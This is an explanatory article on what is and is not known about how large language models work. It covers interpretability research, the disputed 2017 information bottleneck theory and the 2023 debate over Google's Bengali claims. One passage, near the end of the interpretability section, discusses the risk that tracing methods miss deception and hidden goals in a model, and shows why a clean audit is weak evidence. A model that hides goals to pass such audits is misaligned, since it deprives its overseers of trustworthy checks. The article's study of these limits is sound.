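# Claims that AI is an unknowable black box and claims that the box has been opened

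## What is known and unknown about how a large language model works

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, which text is likely to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People inside and outside the industry often call the models black boxes, meaning systems whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose inner workings are hidden, or are puzzling even to those who can look at them. Beisbart (2026) writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why such systems produce a certain output for a given input.

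Since 2017, researchers, companies and investors have also announced several times that someone has opened the black box, and some have called AI unknowable in the same text. Whether the claims conflict depends on which part of the model the speaker means, because engineers know some parts completely and others hardly at all.

### From random numbers to a working model

Nearly every current language model uses the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes its steps. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. A common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each identifier into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which can represent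 the token's possible meanings. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal-related part if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A second step processes each token's vector separately. At the end, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

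All of this is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and any student can learn it. The numbers that do the multiplying are the weights, also called parameters, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. Nobody knows how to choose good values in advance. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, developers start with random ones, show the model a snippet of text and have it predict the next word. They score the prediction with a number called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A probability of 0.20 gives a loss of about 1.61. A separate algorithm then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would shrink the loss, and moves the weight accordingly:

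new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

If the adjustments raise the probability of the correct word to 0.21, the loss falls to about 1.56. Training repeats this trillions of times. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human raters' preferences between outputs.

A model's makers can use the formula to explain every adjustment to a weight during training, but not what the finished weight does. A finished weight is the sum of a vast number of small corrections, each of which suited the text the model was processing at that moment. No designer gave the weight a job, so no design document describes one. In Quanta Magazine, Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared the work to growing tomatoes, where the gardener waters and weeds but still cannot say how the plant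 works.

Keller and Eisenmann also write that engineers know the hardware, down to its logic gates, and the sequence of matrix multiplications that turns input into output, and that they chose the training objective. Yet engineers cannot predict many of a trained model's abilities from the objective, the data and the design together.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained model. The most ambitious branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the model's internal steps. The obvious place to start is the neuron, a hidden unit of the network that responds more or less strongly to each input. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions, such as "military-related words", of what activates the neurons of an older and smaller model, GPT-2. They then checked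 the descriptions against the neurons' behaviour. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the descriptions matched well (a correlation of 0.8 or more) for over 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority.

One reason is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, though Goodfire, an interpretability company, challenged it in late 2026. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron reacts to all three concepts, and its value is −0.5 for both the second and the third, so its activity alone is not enough to distinguish them. A later layer can recover a concept by measuring how far the joint activity of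 both neurons points in that concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, the measurements are 1 for it and −0.5 for each of the others, and a cut-off at zero removes the false ones. If the first two occur together, they interfere, and each measures only 0.5. The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once.

To undo the overlap, researchers train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. It rewrites that activity as a sum of many features, with a penalty that keeps all but a few of them at zero for any given input. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept people can name. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives sports, a specific emotion and a grammatical structure as examples. A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that carries out one step of the computation.

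Finding a concept inside a model is easier than showing that the model uses it. Researchers have long trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, on a network's internal activity. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues built one that told true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy, using the activity of one middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. This shows that the layer contains information about truth, but as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out, it does not necessarily explain how the model uses that information to produce an output. To find that out, researchers have to change something inside the model and see what happens.

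### Five questions and one prompt

*Hyper-Representations* (2024) distinguishes three routes to knowledge about a neural network: examining its behaviour, studying the choices that produced it, and analysing its weights. A somewhat finer division gives five questions against which one can check any claim that a model is, or is no longer, a black box:

- How did its makers build it?
- What did they train it on?
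- What does it tend to do?
- Which internal steps produced a given output?
- Can anyone rule a behaviour out?

One short prompt can serve as an example for all five. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, released in October 2024.

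Anthropic's engineers know fully how they built their model, since they have the code, the settings and every weight. Outsiders know little beyond the fact that it is a transformer, because the weights stay on the company's servers. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Google's Gemma 3, and weights alone contain some evidence of how a model was trained. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes tests in which a language model read the raw weights of a small network and recovered real details of its training. One group of stored averages was near 0.729, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9. PyTorch, a common programming library, by default keeps nine-tenths of the old average at each training step, so the value suggests that training had run for about three steps. But the language model's answers about what the network was for followed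 templates of familiar models and datasets.

The sentence about Dallas may have appeared word for word in the model's training text, in which case "Austin" would be a memorised ending. Only Anthropic can search that text, and even a full list of documents would not show which of them shaped a particular answer. Outsiders therefore have to design tests that work without access to the training text. Keller and Eisenmann recount that GPT-4 reached human level on false-belief tests, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. Critics objected that the published tests were probably in GPT-4's training data, so Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new ones. GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-old children do.

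Anyone with access to a model can study what it tends to do by typing prompts and reading the results. For example, a model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas should name Sacramento when "Oakland" replaces "Dallas". Behavioural tests like this supply most public knowledge about models, but small changes in wording can change the results. In one false-belief test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what the person thinks is inside. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and showed many cases of this sort in which GPT-3.5 passed the original test but failed the altered version. Even after trying thousands of variations, a tester can miss one that makes the model fail.

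**Which internal steps produced a given output?** Lindsey and colleagues investigated whether a model naming the capital of the state containing Dallas first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or goes straight to Austin. They built a replacement model, a more readable imitation of the original in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons. They copied the attention patterns from the original and added the imitation's errors on the prompt as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They then computed how strongly the active features influenced one another, discarded the weak links and grouped related features by hand. In the resulting attribution graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", excite features that promote the output "Austin". A more direct shortcut operates alongside this chain.

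The graph describes the imitation, so the team tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely moved, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals. In the most telling test, they ran the Dallas prompt again, turned the Texas features down and turned up the California features they had identified from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", as it should if the state was an intermediate step, and a memorised sentence about Dallas could not have had that effect. Features for places that were not US states sometimes had to be turned up further, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the same circuit.

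The team estimates that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of the mechanism. A practised reader may spot the key steps of a graph in ten minutes, but needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture and longer to validate it. Researchers are automating parts of this work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to have a language model label the features. Tracing a model requires its weights, so only Anthropic and those it gives access can trace Claude. University groups can study open models. Deng and Jin, for example, extracted 16,384 features per layer from the two smallest versions of Gemma 3 in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026).

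Intervention experiments can also mislead. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers had strong evidence that one part of a model stored a concept, yet could change the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part. In other cases, they switched off a component and other components took over its function. The Dallas result is less vulnerable than most to these problems because the team predicted the effects of several separate interventions and checked the model's final answer each time. However, it covers only one prompt in one small model, which was two years old by October 2026.

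Nobody can rule out a behaviour in a large language model. An attribution graph holds only for a single prompt. The swap experiment shows how the model arrived at "Austin" on one prompt, but not whether some odd phrasing of the same request would yield "Houston". This gap is harmless when the error is a wrong capital, but Lindsey and colleagues also discuss it for deception and hidden goals, where they see a very significant likelihood that their method would miss the computation that matters. They write that a search that finds nothing would justify only a very modest change of mind about whether a model is dangerous.

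If a method often misses dangerous tendencies, a clean result is modest evidence that a model has none. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that the method would catch it one time in four and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls only to 0.10 × 0.75 ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90), or about 7.7 per cent.

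### Three ways for a model to be opaque

The five questions have different answers for different people, which is one reason the phrase "black box" is ambiguous. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks*, about systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity, the condition of being hard to understand. A company or a state may keep the workings secret on purpose. The observer may lack the technical training to follow them. Or the difficulty may come from machine learning itself and the scale at which it becomes useful, so that even experts with full access cannot understand the system.

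Three obstacles to understanding a model can apply at once. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe a high-school student they call Nadeem, who asked in February 2023 whether ChatGPT could help him with his homework. One of the two researchers tested it by asking for a summary of a paper they had written together. ChatGPT invented the author names and added a third dimension to a framework that had only two. The addition was plausible enough that he nearly missed it. He could not find out why ChatGPT made these errors, because OpenAI does not let users inspect the model's weights. Even if it did, the raw numbers would mean nothing to most people, including Nadeem, and a specialist who understood what such numbers are would still face hundreds of billions of them acting together.

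The remedies also differ. Transparency, meaning that a company discloses its training data, instructions and tests, would remedy secrecy. It would show how the company built the model and what it trained the model on, but would do little to help researchers trace the model's internal steps. Clear explanations help people who lack technical training, provided that they can act on what they learn; Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates neuron number 2142 would have helped Nadeem. Only research can remedy complexity, and neither laws nor company statements can produce its results on demand. An outside critic who calls a model a black box may be complaining about the company's secrecy, but a company that uses the term for its own model almost certainly isn't.

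### What it means to understand a model

The word "understand" causes similar trouble. Matt Welsh, a computer scientist and former Harvard professor who had founded an AI start-up, wrote in the January 2023 issue of Communications of the ACM that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". In slides for a talk to the ACM, the computing society that publishes the magazine, he called this a "dirty secret". His example was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers discovered the technique by experiment rather than designing it into the models.

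In the July issue's letters column, W.B. Langdon, a reader in London, objected that nobody understands large conventional software either. He noted that such systems can exceed a billion lines of code and that the people who wrote them leave, yet the world relies on them every day. Welsh replied that people can still read the source code, whereas a large model is "essentially just a bunch of floating point numbers", no easier to untangle than a brain under an electron microscope.

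Welsh's argument is stronger than Langdon's, though his comparison with the brain is overstated. A programmer who opens one function in a billion lines of code finds instructions that a person wrote for a purpose, often with a comment beside them, while someone who opens one weight finds only a number such as 0.0173. Langdon's point about size does not by itself explain that difference. But neuroscientists cannot record every neuron in a living brain and set any of them to a chosen value, whereas people who have a model's weights can do both with the model's artificial neurons. The Dallas swap, two years after the letters, relied on this ability.

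Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, disputed the black-box claim in a 2023 post on the Communications of the ACM blog. "We know exactly how deep learning works," she wrote. She describes the network as a white box full of number-crunching, which seems mysterious because people expect its parts to match human concepts. She sees no reason why an image classifier that recognises dogs should contain a node for "wet nose". Past Western societies sorted personalities by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, she notes, and nobody would expect to find those categories in a network.

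Hill uses "understand" to mean knowing the equations and the training procedure, and in that sense she is right. Welsh uses it to mean knowing the mechanism, that is, being able to say which steps led to an output and what the output would have been if one of them had gone differently. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording had already made this distinction in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that their students understand those lines. After training, anyone can print out the millions of weights, but nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a compact description may or may not exist one day.

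Hill's doubt about human concepts has held up less well than her point about the equations. She was right that individual neurons seldom match the concepts people name. But Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features close enough to "Texas" that replacing it with "California" changed the model's answer from one state capital to the other. The match is still loose, since one feature in the group responds to text about Texas law and government, which hardly matters for a question about Dallas but could matter a good deal in another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues describe their notion of a feature as fuzzy and still changing with the tools.

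## 2017: an information theory said to open the black box

In 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, the systems people called black boxes were mostly classifiers, networks that label an image or predict a diagnosis. Knight (2017), then senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, wrote about them for the magazine that April in *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*. The line under the headline was "No one really knows how the most advanced algorithms do what they do." One of his examples was Deep Patient, a program that a research group at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 people. It predicted disease very well in records it had not processed before, although no expert had given it any rules.

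Knight argued that nobody should use deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, to diagnose deadly diseases or make million-dollar trades until its creators understood it better. Boing Boing's *AI has a legibility problem* (2017) reprinted his passage on the US military, which was spending billions on machine learning while the Department of Defense called explainability a key stumbling block.

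A month before Knight's article, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), two researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, posted *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, which proposed a theory of what happens inside a network during training. Naftali Tishby presented it that summer at a conference in Berlin, and researchers shared the video widely. In September, Quanta Magazine brought the theory to the public in *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017).

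The theory was meant to explain why networks generalise, that is, why they also work on examples outside their training data, which was not Knight's question. If it had been entirely right, the Mount Sinai group would have known why a program trained on 700,000 people also works on the next patient, but that patient's doctor would still not have known why it predicted a particular illness. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby warned that attempts to interpret single weights or neurons "can be meaningless", because a huge number of different networks perform about equally well. Goodfire has since taken nearly the opposite view of neurons. Of the five questions, the theory bears on how training produces a model, and hardly at all on which internal steps led to a given output.

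### Measuring what a layer retains

The theory rests on mutual information, a quantity from the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

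In the main experiment, each input consisted of twelve binary values, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns, or 12 bits. The network had to label each pattern 0 or 1, and since about half the patterns had each label, the label carried about one bit. A layer whose activity reveals exactly which pattern went in has 12 bits of information about the input. But the researchers had chosen a rule under which the patterns fell into 64 groups and the label depended only on the group. A layer could therefore keep only the group, which takes at most 6 bits, and still predict the label as well as possible.

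Tishby had described this kind of economy in 1999 with Fernando Pereira and William Bialek, under the name "information bottleneck". If T is the compressed version of the input, the best T is the one that minimises

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

The first term is the information T keeps about the input, and the second is the information it keeps about the label. The number β sets the weight given to predictive information relative to compression.

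Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby treated each layer of a network as such a T and plotted it as a point on a graph they called the information plane. The horizontal axis shows information about the input, and the vertical axis shows information about the label. Each layer computes its activity only from the layer before it, so it can't have more information than that layer about the input or the label. The points move during training, and their paths are the main evidence for the theory.

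### Fitting, then compression

The networks in the main experiment were tiny, with 282 connections by Quanta Magazine's count. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 of them from different random starting weights and averaged the paths. For a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the points moved up as the layers gained information about the label. They called this the fitting phase, and it is to be expected, since training rewards correct labels. Over thousands of further epochs, the points moved left as the layers lost information about the input, while the network kept most of the information it needed to predict the label. They called this the compression phase and described its discovery and explanation as their main result.

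They attributed it to the randomness of training. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, computes each correction to the weights from a small batch of examples. Early on, corrections from different batches mostly move a weight in the same direction. Once the errors are small, the corrections mostly conflict, and the weights wander almost at random. They argued that this wandering erases details of the input that do not help with the label. "The most important part of learning is actually forgetting," Tishby told Quanta. The magazine gave the example of dog photographs, some of which happen to have houses in the background. Later photos cancel the accidental link between dogs and houses.

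He and Shwartz-Ziv believed that compression largely explained the absence of overfitting, in which a network matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. But when they trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, the layers lost information about the label during compression, and they attributed the resulting overfitting largely to the compression phase. They ended the paper by saying that the findings could explain the success of deep learning "if our findings hold for general networks and tasks".

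By September Tishby had dropped the condition. He and Shwartz-Ziv had since run networks with 330,000 connections on a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits and seen both phases again. "I'm completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon," he told Quanta. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning then at Google and the University of Toronto, had told him by email that the idea "may be the answer to a really major puzzle". The article was more careful than its headline. It called the result a possible answer, limited it to the cases studied, and quoted doubts from Andrew Saxe, a Harvard researcher, who noted that some very large networks seemed to generalise well without a long compression phase.

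### One changed ingredient

Saxe, Bansal and five colleagues then tested the theory in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), first presented at the 2018 ICLR conference. They reran the experiment with the original code and obtained both phases. Then they replaced the function that turns each neuron's summed input into its output.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and flattens out, or saturates, at both ends. Most practical networks of the time used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training in every hidden layer, and the compression phase did not appear. The team repeated the comparison on handwritten digits, with larger networks and another way of estimating information,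 and found the same difference.

The cause is how both teams measured information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into. For the inputs 0.5, 1 and 2, a single tanh neuron with a weight of 1 gives outputs of about 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. These fall into three different bins, so an observer can tell the inputs apart. With a weight of 10, all three outputs exceed 0.999 and land in the top bin. Weights tend to grow during training, so the binned measurement shows a loss of information even though the outputs still differ slightly. In the extreme case, every output falls in one of the two outermost bins, and about one bit remains. ReLU has no upper limit, so large positive outputs stay spread out.

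This undermined the evidence for a general compression phase, but compression could still have mattered where it did occur. Saxe and colleagues therefore tested whether it went together with generalisation. They trained simple linear networks, for which they could calculate both quantities exactly by assuming a fixed amount of noise. None of these networks compressed, yet some generalised well and others overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data compressed but still overfitted. So, at least in small artificial tasks, a network could generalise without compressing or compress without generalising.

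They also removed the randomness that was supposed to cause compression by using full-batch training, which calculates each update from the entire dataset. Tanh networks compressed just as before. Another experiment, with 30 useful inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, partly supported the theory. The hidden layer lost information about the irrelevant inputs, but it did so while the network was learning the task, not in a separate later phase. Saxe and colleagues therefore limited their conclusions to the three claims about ordinary networks, and left open whether the bottleneck principle might help people design new ones.

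### The reply, and the trouble with the ruler

While the critique was still under review for the conference, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response on the public review site OpenReview titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, *Information Bottleneck*, 2022). They wrote that Saxe's team did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe's team ran two more kinds of estimator and again found no compression with ReLU. In 2019 another group used its own new estimator and reported both phases in the disputed ReLU network.

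The reply was right that the choice of estimator matters, but that objection applies to the original experiment too. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that in a network without internal noise and with units such as tanh, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activity, so the exact activity identifies the input. With 4,096 input patterns, the true mutual information is therefore 12 bits throughout training, and with inputs that vary continuously it is infinite. The changes that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had plotted could not be changes in mutual information. When Goldfeld's team made the bins smaller, the falling curves of the 2017 experiment flattened towards the constant 12 bits.

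Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden neuron so that information about the input could change during training. The noise hardly affected performance, and a digit-recognition network averaged 50 errors both with slight noise and without it. In the noisy networks, information about the input sometimes fell during training because inputs with the same label came to produce similar activity. Networks without noise showed the same clustering, and the binned measure tracked it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had therefore plotted a real change in the layout of a network's activity, but described it as a loss of information. Goldfeld's team also found new evidence that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

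### What later work kept

Evidence since then is mixed on whether compression occurs and mostly unfavourable to the claim that it explains generalisation. Following a review by Bernhard Geiger, Lorenzen and colleagues sort earlier experiments by result. Six studies, including the 2017 paper, found a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv was first author of one of the six negative studies, on networks of infinite width, with Alex Alemi of Google, who had praised the theory in Quanta. The studies used different networks and estimators, so these counts can't settle the question.

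Two of these groups tried to improve the measurement. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell let the bins adapt to each network's activity and found that compression does not require saturating units, which counts against Saxe's explanation. However, the amount of compression varied greatly between random starts, and only compression in the last layer went together with better generalisation. Lorenzen's team trained networks whose neurons could take at most 256 different values, which let them count every state and calculate the information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. They concluded that the 2017 result was not simply a product of the bins, and that Saxe was also right that some networks do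 not compress. This is probably the fairest test of the dispute, though it covers small networks and simplified tasks.

Tishby continued to defend the general version. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), a review for physicists that he co-wrote, restates the theory and claims that compression occurs whatever function the neurons use, and that each bit of compression helps generalisation as much as doubling the training data. Some later supporters have changed the theory instead. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that the compression in tanh networks was not a genuine information-theoretic effect, and proposes a different quantity that shows clear compression phases where the standard one fails. This may be a better theory, but it is a new claim that needs its own tests.

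### How far the correction travelled

The announcement reached a wide public through Wired, which reprinted the Quanta article, and a Taiwanese magazine, which published an authorised Chinese translation. In November 2017 a research blog reviewed *Opening the black box of deep neural networks via information* (2017) and said it "fully justifies all of the excitement". Nine days later the blog covered *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017), a critique that was then anonymous, and called it an important update. Beyond such specialist outlets, the correction seems to have spread mainly through conference papers and journals.

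The critiques by Saxe's and Goldfeld's teams had passed peer review by 2019. The paper they criticised had still not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by 2022, according to the list of manuscripts at the start of Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). In July 2026 the Quanta article was still online under its original headline. It included Saxe's early doubts but had no note about the later experiments.

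## 2023: Google's chief executive calls AI a black box on television

On 16 April 2023 the CBS programme "60 Minutes" broadcast a report on Google's work in AI. Microsoft had connected its search engine to a chatbot that February, and Google had just released a rival, Bard. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, interviewed several Google executives, including Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

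According to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, Pelley told viewers in his narration that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". His example was a Google program that had adapted on its own to prompts in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after very little prompting in Bengali the program "can now translate all of Bengali". Pichai said that everyone in the field called an aspect of this a "black box". "You don't fully understand," he explained, and "you can't quite tell why it said this". He added that researchers had some ideas and that their understanding was improving. Pelley objected that Google had nonetheless "turned it loose on society". Pichai began his reply with "Yeah" and then said, "I don't think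 we fully understand how a human mind works either."

The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* attributes the narrator's sentence about Bengali to Pichai. Fox News reported that Pichai claimed Google's programs had "emergent properties", but in the transcript he uses that term only to describe one of two views of such models. The other view, he said, is that they just repeat what they have found online.

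Pichai's black-box remark was narrower than the story around it. It concerned why a model gives a particular answer, the fourth of the five questions, and it was accurate in April 2023. Lindsey and colleagues did not publish their tracing of the Dallas prompt until two years later. The transcript does not include the question Pichai was answering, so the programme's editors may have created the link between his remark and the Bengali example.

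Pichai also defended the release on more practical grounds, saying that Google had launched Bard as a limited experiment, was holding back stronger versions for more testing, and wanted users' reactions so that it could build better safeguards. He called for regulation, laws against abuse and international treaties, and said that such questions were "not for a company to decide". On the programme, Manyika asked Bard about inflation, and it recommended five books that do not exist. Pichai said that such errors were to be expected and that nobody had solved the problem.

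### Bengali in the training data

CBS later told The Daily Beast that the program in the Bengali segment was PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. Google afterwards built PaLM's technology into Bard. Google had already demonstrated PaLM's Bengali in public at its developer conference in May 2022, where Pichai (2022) described a prompt that contained two sample questions in Bengali, with answers in both Bengali and English. PaLM then correctly named the national song of Bangladesh, which he thought unsurprising, since Bengali texts would mention it. It also answered a question about popular pizza toppings in New York, a subject on which he expected less Bengali text. He was impressed because PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

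Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out after the broadcast that Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali among the training data. BuzzFeed News gives its share as 0.026 per cent, and The Daily Beast gives the amount as roughly 194 million tokens. These figures are consistent, since 194 million is about 0.025 per cent of the 780 billion tokens in the whole collection. (Fox News printed 0.006 per cent, which would be only some 47 million tokens.) Even at five tokens per Bengali word, 194 million tokens would be nearly 39 million words, or about 390 novels of 100,000 words each.

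Mitchell concluded that a Bengali prompt merely led the model into "what it knows of Bengali". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Neither was a neutral observer. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) recounts that Google dismissed Mitchell, who had co-led its AI ethics team, in the aftermath of a critical paper on large language models that Bender co-wrote. But Mitchell based her objection on a figure that Google had published, so readers did not have to rely on her word.

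In response, Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate or answer questions, and that PaLM had "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". His response left Pichai's 2022 statement about parallel sentences unresolved.

A month after the broadcast, researchers with access to the training data checked that too. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, used one program to mark the language of each token and another to compare the meaning of sentences in passages that contained both English and a second language. They counted 826,933 passages in Bengali alone and 64,012 that mixed Bengali with English. They found translated sentences in 16,138 of the mixed passages, 43,046 pairs in all. The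 method makes mistakes, and the researchers expect its accuracy to vary between languages, but Pichai's claim could be true only if every one of those pairs were an error.

The count also weakens Post's distinction between completing sentences and translating. One document in the collection is a mathematical abstract in English, followed by the same abstract in French. A model predicting the French text token by token does best if it translates the English. Post was right that Google did not set out to teach PaLM to translate, but the training text included translations in all 44 languages the researchers studied.

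Whether PaLM had prior exposure to Bengali was therefore a question about training data, the second of the five. Any reader of Google's paper could answer it without looking inside the network, and Google could count the parallel sentences whenever it chose.

### Why so little text was enough

Manyika's remark about "very few amounts of prompting" has a fairly ordinary explanation. The short prompt mainly determined which language came out, and most of the skill was already in the weights. Briakou and colleagues had PaLM translate 1,012 English sentences from Wikipedia and scored the results from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters they shared with a human translation. When the prompt labelled the languages in English and gave no examples, the Bengali score was 27.8, and only about two-thirds of the output was in Bengali. When the label was in Bengali, nearly all the output was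 in Bengali and the score rose to 43.5. Adding five sample translations raised it only to 47.2. French reached 70.7 with five examples. Such scores are not strictly comparable between languages, but the gap does not support the phrase "all of Bengali".

It is harder to explain how a model can learn this much from 0.026 per cent of its data. Briakou and colleagues trained two smaller models, of one billion and eight billion weights, with and without the translated passages in the training text. Without them, the one-billion model was much worse at translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English. Its score on BLEU, another 0-to-100 measure, based on matching words and phrases, fell from 12.5 to 5.1. The larger model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Even when its training text was almost entirely English, the larger model scored 17.3, perhaps because some foreign text had slipped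 through the filters and because these languages share an alphabet with English.

Larger models therefore seem to learn more from scattered evidence. The experiment shows little about Bengali, which has its own script and belongs to a group of 29 languages with less training text. Neither small model could translate those languages well enough to be useful.

One possible explanation is that a network stores many concepts once and uses them in several languages. Lindsey and colleagues later found evidence of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activated many of the same features, along with separate features for the language of the answer. If PaLM worked similarly, a modest amount of Bengali text could have connected the language to knowledge acquired mostly from English, such as the usual toppings on a New York pizza. Nobody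 has published a similar analysis of PaLM, so this remains a guess.

### The dispute over emergence

The word "emergent" added to the confusion because people used it differently. Pelley meant skills that nobody expected, and Post meant skills that Google had not deliberately trained. A 2022 paper by Jason Wei, then at Google, and his colleagues made the term popular, and used it for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Translation from the 29 languages seems to fit the paper's definition. With five examples in the prompt, the average BLEU score was 0.8 for the one-billion-parameter model, 6.6 for the eight-billion-parameter model and 35.4 for PaLM.

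Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a test gives a mark only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a mark is p multiplied by itself ten times:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
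|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that improves steadily will seem to have no ability at first and then gain it suddenly. When the Stanford group scored the same outputs with metrics that give partial credit, several of the reported jumps became smooth curves.

Defenders of emergence reply that an almost correct answer to a sum is still wrong, so the jump is real for users. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it does not make the underlying change sudden. The smooth curves also do not explain how the model does the task. PaLM's translation scores cannot settle whether the change was sudden. They use BLEU, which gives partial credit, and this is evidence against the jump being purely an artefact of marking. But three model sizes are too few to tell a leap from a steep curve, and Google had also trained the largest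 model on far more text.

### The comparison with the human mind

Bender called Pichai's reply to Pelley a "rhetorical sleight of hand". She wrote that Pelley had asked why a company was releasing a system it did not understand, and that companies do not turn humans loose on society. Manyika had also undercut the comparison with humans earlier in the programme, when he explained that Bard sometimes sounds human because it learned from human writing and added, "There's nobody there."

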